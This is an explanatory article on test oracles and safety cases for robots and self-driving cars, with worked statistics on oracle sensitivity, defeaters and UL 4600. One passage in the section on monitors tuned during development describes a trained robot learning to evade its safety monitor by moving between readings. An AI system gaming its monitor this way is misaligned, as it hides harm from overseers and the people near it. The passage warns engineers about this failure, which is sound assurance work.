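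The score also depends heavily on which faults the testers plant. An earlier tool for robot software, ROSMutation, altered the calls that programs make to the robot's messaging system, and one package's tests killed only about 41% of 1,260 mutants. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that the different kind of fault explains the lower score, though the programs and tests also differed.

### From 126 driving metrics to an oracle

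Engineers can also use planted faults to choose an oracle's thresholds. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) wanted to detect software that drives badly without crashing. They screened 2,270 abstracts of research on human drivers and drew 126 metrics from 281 papers. Typical metrics are the variation in a car's speed, its distance from the centre of the lane, and the time a driver takes to brake.

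Their simulator, made by the online school Udacity, had one car and no other traffic, so they dropped the metrics that involve other vehicles, pedestrians, lane changes or traffic signs. They also dropped metrics that only one paper had used or that need a target value, which left 26. Because distance to a pedestrian was among the dropped metrics, the resulting oracle cannot detect when a car passes people too closely.

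The team then had 63 people watch video clips of 10 to 15 seconds and rate the driving from 1 (very low) to 5 (excellent). Of the 26 metrics, 25 correlated with the ratings on at least one of three tracks. The car's average distance from the lane centre had the strongest correlation overall, at −0.64. The raters' agreement was only "fair" on a standard scale for most of the 12 questionnaires, and the team discarded two questionnaires with even lower agreement.

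An oracle built from n of these metrics passes a stretch of road x if every metric stays within its threshold:

O(x) = m₁(x) ≤ t₁ ∧ … ∧ mₙ(x) ≤ tₙ.

To avoid false alarms on a good driver, each threshold must be at least as high as the worst value that driver reached, or at least as low if the metric falls as driving gets worse. In the paper's example, a good driver scores 0.4 and 0.9 on one metric over two stretches of road, and a mutant scores 1.4 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 causes no false alarms but catches the mutant only on the first stretch. A threshold of 0.4 catches the mutant on both stretches but raises one false alarm on the good driver.

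For the main experiment, Jahangirova and colleagues made 50 mutants each of DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, two neural networks that steer the car. They removed 39 mutants that crashed or crossed a line, because a much simpler oracle would catch those. They set the thresholds using DAVE-2 and its mutants, then tested the oracles on Chauffeur and its 33 remaining mutants. A mutant counted as killed if the oracle raised an alarm on at least one stretch of the track. The table shows some of the 28 combinations they tried.

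| Metrics in the oracle | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | False alarms on Chauffeur | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 28 stretches | 0 | 1 of 33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 33 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| 7 | 0 | 11 | 33 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 24 |

Jahangirova and colleagues report that their oracles kill 73% to 100% of the mutants, with false alarms on 0% to 7% of the stretches. The 100% deserves less weight than it seems to, because one alarm counts as a kill, and an oracle that raises two false alarms on the unaltered Chauffeur would "kill" that program too. Only the oracles without false alarms separate the mutants from the original, and the best of these kills 24 of 33, or 73%. It is also the best of many combinations on the same mutants, so it would probably kill a smaller share of a fresh set.

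The thresholds don't transfer reliably between drivers, either. The seven-metric oracle raised no alarm on DAVE-2 but raised alarms on 11 of Chauffeur's 28 stretches.

The study shows that two or more metrics together can detect changes in driving that a collision monitor would miss, and that a single metric may detect almost none of them. However, these figures don't measure how often the metrics detect harmful driving. The team removed 39 mutants, including those most likely to hurt somebody, and the paper reports no human ratings of the 33 used in the final test, some of which may have driven acceptably.

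### Two oracles on the same runs

A second oracle can expose errors in the first without any planted faults, but driving simulators often come with their own oracles, which makes such comparisons awkward. *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* (Evans, Soffa and Elbaum, 2020) therefore introduces a small language for writing oracles separately from the simulator and the driving software. Each oracle is a set of scoring functions and a rule for combining their results. One function might subtract a point for every recorded moment above the speed limit, and another might subtract a point each time the car drives on a line for more than three seconds. An oracle can also require that the car reach its destination, or that one event follow another within a set time.

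The team rewrote three existing oracles in the language: the grading rubric of a Udacity course project, the scoring of the 2019 CARLA Challenge (a driving competition held in simulation), and the checks that come with Apollo. They applied all three to 474 students' solutions to the Udacity project. They ran each solution 30 times and ranked it under each oracle by its average score.

To compare two rankings of n systems, they used Spearman's coefficient, which without ties is

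ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between system i's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. One pair of oracles had a strong correlation and the other two pairs only a moderate one. Even a strong correlation leaves room for disagreement where it matters. If one oracle ranks five systems 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, ρ is 0.8, but the two oracles pick different winners.

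Evans and colleagues conclude that existing oracles don't evaluate driving software consistently. The rankings can't show which oracle is best. Each oracle may be a reasonable measure of something different, since a course rubric doesn't have to reward the same things as a competition.

If two oracles give pass or fail verdicts on whether a run was harmful and they disagree, one of them is wrong. When they disagree on D runs, their errors add up to at least D, so at least one oracle is wrong on D/2 runs or more. The two motorway rules that Hekmatnejad and colleagues compared gave different verdicts on 403 of 1,000 runs. If we read both as verdicts on harm, at least one rule was wrong on 202 runs or more.

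Agreement between oracles sets no such limit on their errors, but engineers can use the overlap to estimate sensitivity if they assume that one oracle is as likely to catch the harmful runs the other found as the ones it missed. Suppose oracle A correctly fails 60 harmful runs, oracle B correctly fails 50, and 40 runs are on both lists. A caught 40 of the 50 that B found, so its sensitivity is about 80%. That implies about 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 harmful runs, of which the two oracles found 70. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

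The method assumes that B's catches are a fair sample of all the harmful runs. If both oracles monitor only collisions and speed, and the robot blocked the hallway in another 30 runs, the true total is 105 and A's sensitivity is 57%, but the overlap between the two lists is unchanged. High agreement between model judges and people has the same weakness when both look for the same hazards.

### The Oz weeding robot in simulation and in the field

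Field tests are a more independent source of evidence than a second oracle, because real robots fail in ways that nobody wrote down. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated and field tests of Oz, a robot that weeds between rows of vegetables. Oz weighs 120 kilograms with its tools, moves at 0.4 metres per second, and makes a U-turn at the end of each row, guided by red stakes. Its maker, the French company Naïo Technologies, had used simulation only for a quick check before field tests, and the new software had passed that check.

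Researchers at the French laboratory LAAS generated 80 random crop fields and ran each five times, for 400 runs in about 24 hours. They learned the field test results only after analysing their own simulation results. Nobody had a written definition of correct behaviour, so they worked out eight checks with Naïo's engineers.

| Check | Runs that failed it |
|---|---|
| The U-turn takes five to seven manoeuvres | 0 |
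| The robot keeps a reference distance from the vegetables | Not used for the verdict |
| The robot weeds the rows in the right order | 70 |
| Speed stays below the maximum | Switched off |
| The robot hits no vegetables or stakes | 142 |
| The robot stays inside the field | 57 |
| The robot knows its own position precisely enough | Not used for the verdict |
| The robot stops promptly after reporting an error | 14 |

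The team treated the two unused checks as matters of performance. It switched off the speed check because the simplified physics ignored engine braking and made the robot seem too fast on slopes. With the remaining five checks, 192 of the 400 runs failed. Of the 80 fields, 23 had both passes and fails across their five runs.

Meanwhile, Naïo's staff observed 23 navigation failures in five field sessions and traced them to their causes.

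| Problem | Field failures | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty U-turns | 15 | Found |
| Poor reaction when the robot loses sight of the row | 4 | Found |
| The robot sees one red stake as two | 2 | Not reproduced |
| Slow alignment at the start of a row | 1 | Reproduced, but missed by the original checks |
| Skidding | 1 | Not reproduced |
| Too little room for the U-turn | 0 | Found |

*Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides on the same project, reports that simulation found the problems behind 20 of the 23 field failures (87%). That count includes the alignment problem, which the researchers detected in simulation only after the field tests had drawn attention to it. They then changed the unused distance check to look for large distances from the vegetables and track how fast the distance varied. The new version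 found runs where the robot left the first two or three metres of a row unweeded. The original five checks found the problems behind 19 of the 23 failures (83%), but only two of the five problems.

The misses had different causes. The simulated camera images were too crisp to produce double vision, and the simulated wheels didn't skid realistically, so no oracle could have caught those two problems. The simulated robot did show the alignment problem, but none of the oracle's active checks measured it. Robert and colleagues recommend recording as much data as possible and analysing it after the runs, so that a team can add a missing check without rerunning the simulations.

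Simulation also revealed a problem that the field staff hadn't reported. The robot needed more room for its U-turns than the 1.5 metres it was allowed beyond the stakes. Naïo confirmed this and changed the conditions of use. The overshoot may have happened unnoticed in the field, since the operators didn't measure the manoeuvres. Field observers also miss some harms, and any harm that both they and the oracle miss is absent from both tables.

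All 14 late stops were false alarms caused by a mistake in the simulation's own code. The researchers couldn't review every failed run with Naïo, so some of the other failures may also have been false alarms.

The tests were still worth running. In a day, an oracle with five working checks, in a simulator with crude physics, found the fault behind most of the field failures. Naïo rewrote the U-turn function from scratch. A fault that causes many bad runs gives the oracle many chances to catch it. Even with a sensitivity of 0.3, an oracle has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmful runs, if its misses are independent. So an oracle can be good at finding faults even when a pass from it is weak evidence that the run was harmless.

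The Oz study measures how many problems the tests found but doesn't give the share of harmful runs that the oracle marked as failures. The problems were mostly damaged crops and missed weeds, which occur often enough to show up in a few field sessions. For a rare and serious harm, such as a robot crushing a hand, a team can't wait for enough cases to occur in the field. Planted faults may then be the only way to estimate the oracle's sensitivity, and they work only for harms that somebody has thought of. A team can therefore use a known sensitivity to adjust a bound on the failure rate only for those harms.

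### Lucky passes and unavoidable crashes

Every estimate of a miss rate depends on which runs it counts. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that many test methods count the wrong ones. They call a method valid to the extent that it avoids false acceptance and false rejection. Their term "false acceptance" is broader than "false pass" because it includes runs that the car passed by luck, even if those runs were harmless.

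Their example is a car that joins a main road while another vehicle approaches. The car is x_e metres from the merge point at speed v_e, the other vehicle is x_a metres away at speed v_a, and the danger zone extends d metres on either side of that point. If neither changes speed, they can collide only when

|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a.

At equal speeds and with d = 5 metres, this means their distances from the merge point differ by at most 10 metres. If a tester picks both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, the condition holds in only 19% of runs, so a car that ignores all other traffic passes at least 81% of them. Li and colleagues would count only runs in which the car has to change its speed to avoid failing.

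False rejection occurs when a test leaves the car no safe option. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous traffic situations, which attributed 151 of 192 simulated accidents to the other vehicles. By the definition of harm used here, failing those runs was still correct. But a team that measures sensitivity on such crashes learns mainly that its oracle detects crashes. An earlier paper by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), proposes calculating from the car's braking and acceleration which situations have at least one safe solution, and testing only those.

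Repeated cases also distort the count. Another test generator, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in irrelevant objects. If an oracle caught all 52, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 93% if every accident were counted as independent, but about 40% if only the four distinct ones were counted.

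Li and colleagues also tested eight open-source driving systems, four of them built around neural networks that turn sensor data directly into driving. In at least one type of scenario, five of the eight passed hard tests but failed easier versions of them, with unsafe behaviour in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases for those scenarios. Testers often assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it, but they need to test the easier versions too.

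Their standard for a meaningful pass works well for merges and junctions, where the danger comes from failing to react. It works less well for other harms, because a robot can also do damage when nothing requires it to react. The tea robot had no conflict to resolve when it parked in the hallway, so a rule that counted only runs with a conflict would have excluded that run.

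## What passes can support in a safety case

A company that wants to sell the tea robot has to convince a regulator, an insurer or its own board that the robot is safe enough. It does this with a safety case, which UL 4600 defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (quoted in Koopman and Widen). Simulated passes serve as evidence in this argument, often without any mention of the oracle that produced them.

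### From 10,000 passes to "the robot is safe"

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a common notation in which the main claim is at the root, a stated strategy splits each claim into narrower ones, and evidence supports the narrowest. For the tea robot, the main claim might be "The robot is safe for use in private homes." A narrower claim would be "The robot harms nobody while serving hot drinks," and the evidence for it might be a report on 10,000 simulated runs.

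Claims about test results tend to get stronger as they move from the test system to the board. The test system's output supports the sentence "None of the three monitors raised an alarm in 10,000 runs." The engineer who writes the report shortens this to "No failures in 10,000 scenarios." The safety case cites the report under the claim that the robot harms nobody, and a summary for the board says that 10,000 scenarios have shown the robot to be safe. The first sentence is true and easy to check. The second assumes that every harm would have set off an alarm, and the later ones also assume that the simulator resembles a home. A board member reading the summary can't tell how many monitors were used.

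The author can prevent this by giving the oracle its own branch of the tree. One claim would be that, according to the monitors, the robot hit nothing, stayed below 0.8 metres per second and delivered the cup upright. Another would state how many harmful runs of each kind those monitors catch, with separate evidence such as planted faults. Ratiu and colleagues call a gap that could invalidate the main claim an "assurance deficit", and one of the causes they list is an incomplete breakdown of a claim into narrower ones. A safety case that cites passes without a claim about the oracle is incomplete in this way.

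### How low a harm rate the passes can show

Suppose that each run sets off an alarm with the same unknown probability a, independently of the others. The probability of no alarms in n runs is (1 − a)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of a at which a clean campaign would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05, so a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 runs without an alarm, the bound is 0.0003, or three alarms in 10,000 runs.

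This limits the rate of alarms, which is lower than the rate of harm if the oracle misses some harmful runs. If a kind of harm occurs in a share h of runs and the oracle catches a share s of them, that harm sets off alarms at the rate h·s. A clean campaign then gives h·s ≤ 3/n, or

h ≤ 3/(n·s).

| Sensitivity s | Bound on the harm rate after 10,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a bound of 0.0003 |
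|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.0003 | 10,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.0015 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | None | No number is enough |

With s = 0, the probability of a clean campaign is (1 − h·0)ⁿ = 1 for any h and n. The team can't learn anything about spills from further runs until it raises s above zero, for instance by adding the monitor that calculates the angle of the tea's surface.

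Even with a perfect oracle, 10,000 passes without a failure support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below about 0.0003 per run. A household that orders four cups a day generates 1,460 runs a year, so at that rate it could still have one harmful run about every two years. If the oracle's sensitivity were 0.2, meaning it caught only one in five harmful runs, the same passes would allow about two harmful runs a year.

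Because the bound depends on n·s, a slow and thorough oracle can be worth the computing time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes an automated set-up in which the oracle, an executable formal specification, took up most of the computing time. If a team replaces a faster check with a thorough oracle, and this halves the number of runs from 10,000 to 5,000 but raises the sensitivity from 0.2 to 0.95, the bound falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0006.

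The team can't use an average sensitivity to bound the total rate of harm. If no run contains more than one kind of harm, the alarm rate is Σhᵢsᵢ, and all the harm could be of the kind that the oracle catches least. The bound on the total is therefore 3/(n·s_min), where s_min is the lowest sensitivity for any kind. In the earlier planted-fault example, the oracle caught 80% of harmful runs overall but none of the spills. Dividing by 0.8 would give a bound of 0.0004, but s_min is 0, so the runs don't bound the total rate.

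The formula also assumes that situations come up in the runs as often as they would in real use. Many test campaigns violate this assumption by design. Koopman and colleagues note in their report for Five AI that sampling situations at their expected frequencies yields an estimate of the failure rate but covers rare cases thinly. A directed search finds more defects but doesn't provide that estimate. Finding no failures in 10,000 attempts of such a search is encouraging, but the team can't put the 10,000 into the formula. The team also can't count passes from an earlier version of the software without arguing that the changes since then were harmless.

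### When the sensitivity is uncertain

Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) found in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that when an imperfect oracle misses some failures, the usual reliability calculation makes testers too confident. Testers may still be able to reach a very low bound on the failure rate, but their confidence in that bound can be limited unless they make very strong assumptions about how well they detect failures. Ammann and colleagues thought such assumptions unlikely to hold in practice.

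A simple calculation shows how such a limit can arise. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 75% chance that the tea robot never scalds anybody and a 25% chance that it does so often. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that the spill monitor is blind, whichever kind of robot it is. After enough clean runs, only two explanations remain. Either the robot is safe (0.75), or it is dangerous and the monitor is blind (0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125). Her confidence that the robot is safe is then

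0.75 / (0.75 + 0.0125) ≈ 98.4%,

and no number of further passes will raise it. If a few planted spills convince her that the chance of a blind monitor is only 0.5%, the limit rises to 99.8%. A handful of tests of the monitor can therefore achieve what another million tests of the robot can't.

Confidence can even fall as passes accumulate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) calculates the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's existing beliefs. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 runs and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000, but has some doubt that the runs are independent. Her lowest confidence first rises with the number of failure-free runs and later falls.

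Software that fails once in 100,000 runs has only about a 0.005% chance of completing a million independent runs without failing. The assessor's confidence drops because, after a clean record that long, she has to take other explanations seriously. Salako and Zhao name two: the tests may all have been easy, or the oracle may have missed true failures. If the software could be entirely free of faults, her confidence levels off instead of falling, as in the tea calculation. Salako and Zhao don't expect driverless cars to be fault-free, because they rely on imperfect machine learning, and the same goes for most robots that use it.

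In this method, a small doubt about whether runs are independent can greatly weaken the result. For software that can't be assumed perfect, 100,000 failure-free runs gave a 99% bound of 0.000047 on the failure rate if the runs were certain to be independent. A 0.35% prior probability that failures cluster raised the bound to 0.1. These are worst cases because the method uses the most pessimistic beliefs that the assessor hasn't ruled out, and an engineer who knows the oracle well could reasonably be more confident. Salako and Zhao advise gathering evidence that rules out the pessimistic explanations.

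They also find that a few failures can leave an assessor more confident than none, because failures mixed with successes show that the runs aren't all bound to turn out the same way. An imperfect oracle adds another reason, because three correct fails for spilled tea in 10,000 runs prove that the oracle can detect a spill, which a clean record doesn't.

### Defeaters for the tea robot

Assessors need to record such doubts in the safety case. They can do this with defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound. In eliminative argumentation,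 engineers build confidence in a claim by raising defeaters and removing them one at a time.

For the tea robot, the claim is "The robot harms nobody while serving hot drinks," and the evidence is "No monitor raised an alarm in 10,000 runs." Suppose the team has now added monitors for the hob and the cup's tilt.

| Defeater | Type | How the team could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A real arm spilled tea when it stopped sharply | Rebutting | Repeat the stop with a cup of coloured water |
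| The speed monitor stays quiet when a value is undefined | Undermining | Feed it invented records and rerun it on old logs |
| The hob was already on in many runs, so the rule never applied | Undermining | Count the runs that triggered the rule |
| Nobody listed the places where the robot mustn't park | Undercutting | Ask residents, including one who uses a wheelchair |
| The simulator contains no liquid | Undercutting | Add a proxy and check it with a real cup |
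| A full cup spills at less than the 20-degree limit | Undercutting | Measure spills at several fill levels |
| Nobody knows what share of harmful runs the monitors catch | Undercutting | Plant faults of each kind |

A reviewer who inspects only the logs and the monitors' code can find the undermining defeaters but miss all the undercutting ones. A run can pass with accurate logs and correct code even though someone was scalded.

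*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, to advanced AI models and explains what to do with defeaters. The team gathers evidence on each defeater and can drop those the evidence refutes, but it has to change the argument or the system for those the evidence sustains. It may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, but the case isn't complete until the team has dealt with every defeater. For example, the missing liquid is a real problem, so the team adds the surface-angle monitor. It then finds that a full cup still spills and reprograms the robot to leave 3 centimetres free below the rim. The remaining doubt is that a resident might top up the cup.

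"The list of harms is incomplete" is a defeater that no team can refute, so it belongs in every safety case as a residual doubt. It could easily become a stock phrase that people copy without reading. The team can make it useful by recording who helped to draw up the list, what methods they used, and which events in the field would reopen the question. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to document defeaters, points out that new ones keep emerging during audits and maintenance. Assessors can't examine doubts that engineers don't record, and according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, because they routinely question their own arguments.

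### What UL 4600 requires

The central requirement of UL 4600 is a safety case. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used light road vehicles as its worked example. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added trucks in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The American National Standards Institute's online store still listed it as the most recent edition in June 2026. The standard can also apply to mining, farming and maintenance machines and to light drones.

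UL states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The standard defines a product as "safe" if the remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. Koopman and Widen conclude that the creator of the safety case has to say what "safe" means. A company that followed UL 4600 would therefore choose its own harms, monitors and thresholds, and argue that they are good enough.

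The main check on this freedom is an assessment. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that an independent assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor may work for the same company as the developers. Experts within the development team judge the technical substance. The assessment report states how far the product conforms to the standard but not what the safety case contains, so a customer who hears that a robot conforms doesn't learn which monitors were used to test it.

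A traceability audit can expose harms that were lost between the hazard log and the monitors, but it is less likely to reveal a harm that nobody logged. The long lists of topics in UL 4600 help teams find those missing harms. The standard calls these topics prompt elements and grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, with a separate class for pitfalls. The scope statement from UL (2023) describes the lists as non-exhaustive and calls for teams to add their own topics. It covers the effects of "potentially imprecise, inaccurate, or incomplete simulation models", as well as defects in engineering tools. A simulator that does not model liquid fits the first description. A monitor that ignores undefined values would plausibly count as a defective tool.

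A team can exclude a difficult condition from the robot's intended use, but it then has to argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow, where the safety case still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast. By the same reasoning, a company that approves its robot only for lidded cups would have to say what happens when somebody hands it an open one.

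The standard's scope excludes the specific intended function (such as "fragile cargo delivery"), decisions about how much risk society should accept, and mechanical matters such as sharp edges and pinch points. The safety case should still refer to these topics where they are relevant, but the standard doesn't provide detailed prompts for them. A team could work through every prompt and find nothing about carrying hot tea past an armchair or catching a finger in the robot arm's elbow joint. UL expects product-specific standards to fill some of these gaps.

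A safety case could treat test oracles the way the standard treats perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the version of the standard that went to a vote in December 2019. Clause 8.4.1 of that version requires a manufacturer that claims acceptable perception to report at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. A monitor used as a test oracle is also a detector, so a team could report the monitor's false passes and false alarms in the same way.

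### A public oracle with an official threshold

In the Five AI report, Koopman and colleagues proposed a different arrangement, in which a British certification authority would keep a catalogue of scenarios and independent test houses would run each company's driving software through it in simulation. A publicly described oracle would judge the runs, and the authority would set the overall safety threshold.

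The oracle would have three parts. A generator would predict what the vehicle should do in each test, a comparator would compare that with what the vehicle did, and an evaluator would decide whether the two are close enough. The predictions would draw on a "Digital Highway Code", a machine-readable version of traffic law and good driving practice, which would have to be written first. The report warns against judging driving by collisions alone, because bad driving often ends without one and a collision is occasionally the safest choice available.

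Under this arrangement, a company would no longer set the threshold it has to meet. Publishing the oracle would also let outsiders look for missing harms. A fire brigade, for example, could point out that the oracle doesn't cover a car parked across the station's exit. But if every company's cars were tested against the same oracle, a harm missing from it would go unnoticed in all of them.

A car could also meet a single overall threshold while failing a rare scenario, because the authority would weight scenarios by how likely they are. If a child running out between parked cars makes up one encounter in 5,000, a car that fails this scenario every time could still score 99.98%. The report acknowledges this problem when discussing how to choose test cases, which it says should reflect the size of the possible loss as well as its frequency.

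Companies would see the oracle's specification but not every scenario. If a car failed a private scenario, its developer would receive only a general description, such as that the car failed in an interaction with a cyclist. Koopman and colleagues hope that this will lead developers to improve how the car handles cyclists in general instead of "gaming" one test. Developers could still adapt the car's behaviour to the published oracle.

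### Monitors that developers tune against

A monitor can lose value as evidence even when developers fix failures in good faith. Suppose 100 runs in a first campaign of 10,000 are harmful, and a tilt monitor catches 90 of them. The other ten are spills from a level cup, which the monitor can't detect. The developers fix everything that set off an alarm, and the next campaign of 10,000 runs raises no alarms. Using the measured sensitivity of 0.9, the team calculates an upper bound of 0.00033 on the harm rate. But the ten spills still occur, so the true rate is 0.001, three times the bound. The sensitivity of 0.9 was correct for the old software, but it is zero for the new software because the monitor can't detect any of the remaining harms.

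This happens when the oracle misses certain harms systematically, not when it misses them by chance. If each spill had a 10% chance of falling between two readings, the missed spills would have the same causes as the detected ones, so the same fixes would prevent both.

Training a robot with the same monitor used to test it makes the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many behaviours and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. If each alarm lowers the score, the program learns to avoid alarms, possibly in ways that no engineer would have thought of. For example, a robot could learn to approach people in short bursts between the monitor's readings. If the monitor then raises no alarm in the safety tests, this shows that training worked, but it is little evidence that the robot avoids harms the monitor can't detect.

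Choosing among versions has a similar effect, even if nobody tunes anything. Software with a true alarm rate of 0.0003 has about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 runs without an alarm. If a team tests up to 20 such versions and releases the first with no alarms, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of finding one to release. If its safety case reports only the last campaign, the team would claim 95% confidence that the alarm rate is below 0.0003, even though the search was more likely than not to produce a clean campaign from software at that rate.

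A team can protect its evidence by withholding some monitors from the developers and using them only to judge a finished version. These should measure something different from the training monitors, such as water spilled from a real cup. Every result the developers learn makes the reserved monitors a little less independent, so giving general feedback, as in the Five AI proposal, helps here too. The team should also plant new faults in the tuned software and estimate the sensitivity again.

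### What field indicators can catch

Some engineers would answer all these doubts by pointing out that testing continues after release. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which compare a measured quantity with a threshold to check a claim in the safety case while the product is in use. Lagging indicators count past losses, such as burns. Leading indicators track warning signs, such as sharp stops with a full cup. Ratiu and colleagues cite a note in the standard under which lagging indicators alone aren't acceptable.

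*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues for relying on feedback from deployment when a developer has good reason to expect that a car is acceptably safe but is still too uncertain to be confident of it. The developer should start with a small pilot fleet, monitor it actively and respond to every incident, including near misses, without waiting for crashes to accumulate.

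Field data can correct some silent passes that no amount of simulation could. In a real home, a moisture sensor on the robot's tray can detect a tea spill that the simulator could not represent. Similarly, according to Ratiu and colleagues, prompt 5.4.3.2 of UL 4600 requires SPIs to support evidence about aspects of a product that are difficult to reproduce. Another prompt highly recommends comparing the losses predicted by leading indicators with those that later occurred. If the team's simulations implied at most 15 spills in 10,000 cups and the sensors detect 80, the team knows that its oracle or its simulator is wrong.

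This approach works better for common harms than for rare ones. If 1,000 homes each order four cups a day and 0.15% of deliveries cause harm, six harmful deliveries occur every day. Even if residents report only one in ten, the company hears of about four a week. A harm that occurs once in a million deliveries would happen about every 250 days, and at the same reporting rate the company would hear of it about once in seven years.

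When an SPI crosses its threshold, the claim it checks is false, but as with a test oracle, the claim can also be false while the SPI stays within its limits. Ratiu and colleagues list this weakness among the challenges to their own argument for SPIs, along with the possibility that no set of indicators is sufficient for a complex system in a changing world. If a company derives its SPIs from the same hazard log as its monitors, both will miss the robot in the hallway.

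Ratiu and colleagues suggest using indicators, called meta-SPIs, to check the other indicators. One raises an alarm when a loss occurs but no lower-level SPI has crossed its threshold. If a resident reports a burn and the spill indicator shows nothing unusual, the company learns that the spill indicator is inadequate. This works only if somebody records the event as a loss. A resident who can't get to the bathroom may never report it, and if she does, customer service may file her call under "navigation".

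Field monitoring therefore works well for harms that the simulator can't show, but poorly for harms that nobody listed, unless the company also collects information that doesn't depend on its list. Clause 16.3.3 of UL 4600 covers using other data to validate and improve the SPIs. For the tea robot, that data could include complaints in residents' own words and a record of every time somebody pushes the robot while it is parked. If the record shows that people in one home push it aside several times a day, always at the same spot in the hallway, an engineer can look at the floor plan and work out why.
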